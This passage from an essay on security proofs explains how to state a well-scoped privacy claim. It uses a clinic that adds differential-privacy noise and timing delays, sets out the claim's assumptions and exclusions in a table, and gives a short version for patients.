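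Even Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and let testers concentrate on the rest. An attack outside a theorem's assumptions doesn't disprove the theorem, but it does refute any claim that the theorem covers the whole product. Krawczyk's mistake was to make such a claim about practical implementations.

### What a well-scoped claim states

Goldreich asks designers to define their goals and assumptions clearly and to show rigorously that the goals follow from the assumptions. For a deployed system, the goals have to cover the attacker's observations and the assumptions the hardware. The clinic that adds noise to its patient counts and response times could publish the following claim.

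| Part of the claim | The clinic's wording |
|---|---|
| Secret | Whether any one patient's record is in the database |
| Attacker | A researcher with an account, who may know every other record |
| Observations | The noisy counts and the time each query takes |
| Limit | Two queries in total, with ε = 2 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ for both together |
| Assumptions | One record changes the running time by at most 5 milliseconds, and generating the noise always takes the same time |
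| Evidence | A proof for the noise and the delay, and measurements for the two assumptions about time |
| Exclusions | Clinic staff, researchers who pool their answers, memory use and power draw |
| Validity | One named version of the software on one named processor |

A claim should state the evidence for it because a proof and a set of measurements fail in different ways. If the 5-millisecond limit is wrong, the clinic can keep the proof and recalculate the delay. The claim should also name known exclusions, as the papers on seL4 and Mirage do, since most readers will not notice a missing channel.

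Few patients would read such a table, so the clinic also needs a short version. It could write: "Researchers who see our answers and how long each answer takes can learn very little about whether you are in our database. This does not protect your records from our own staff." This version omits the numbers but still identifies the attacker, what the attacker can see, and the most important exclusion.
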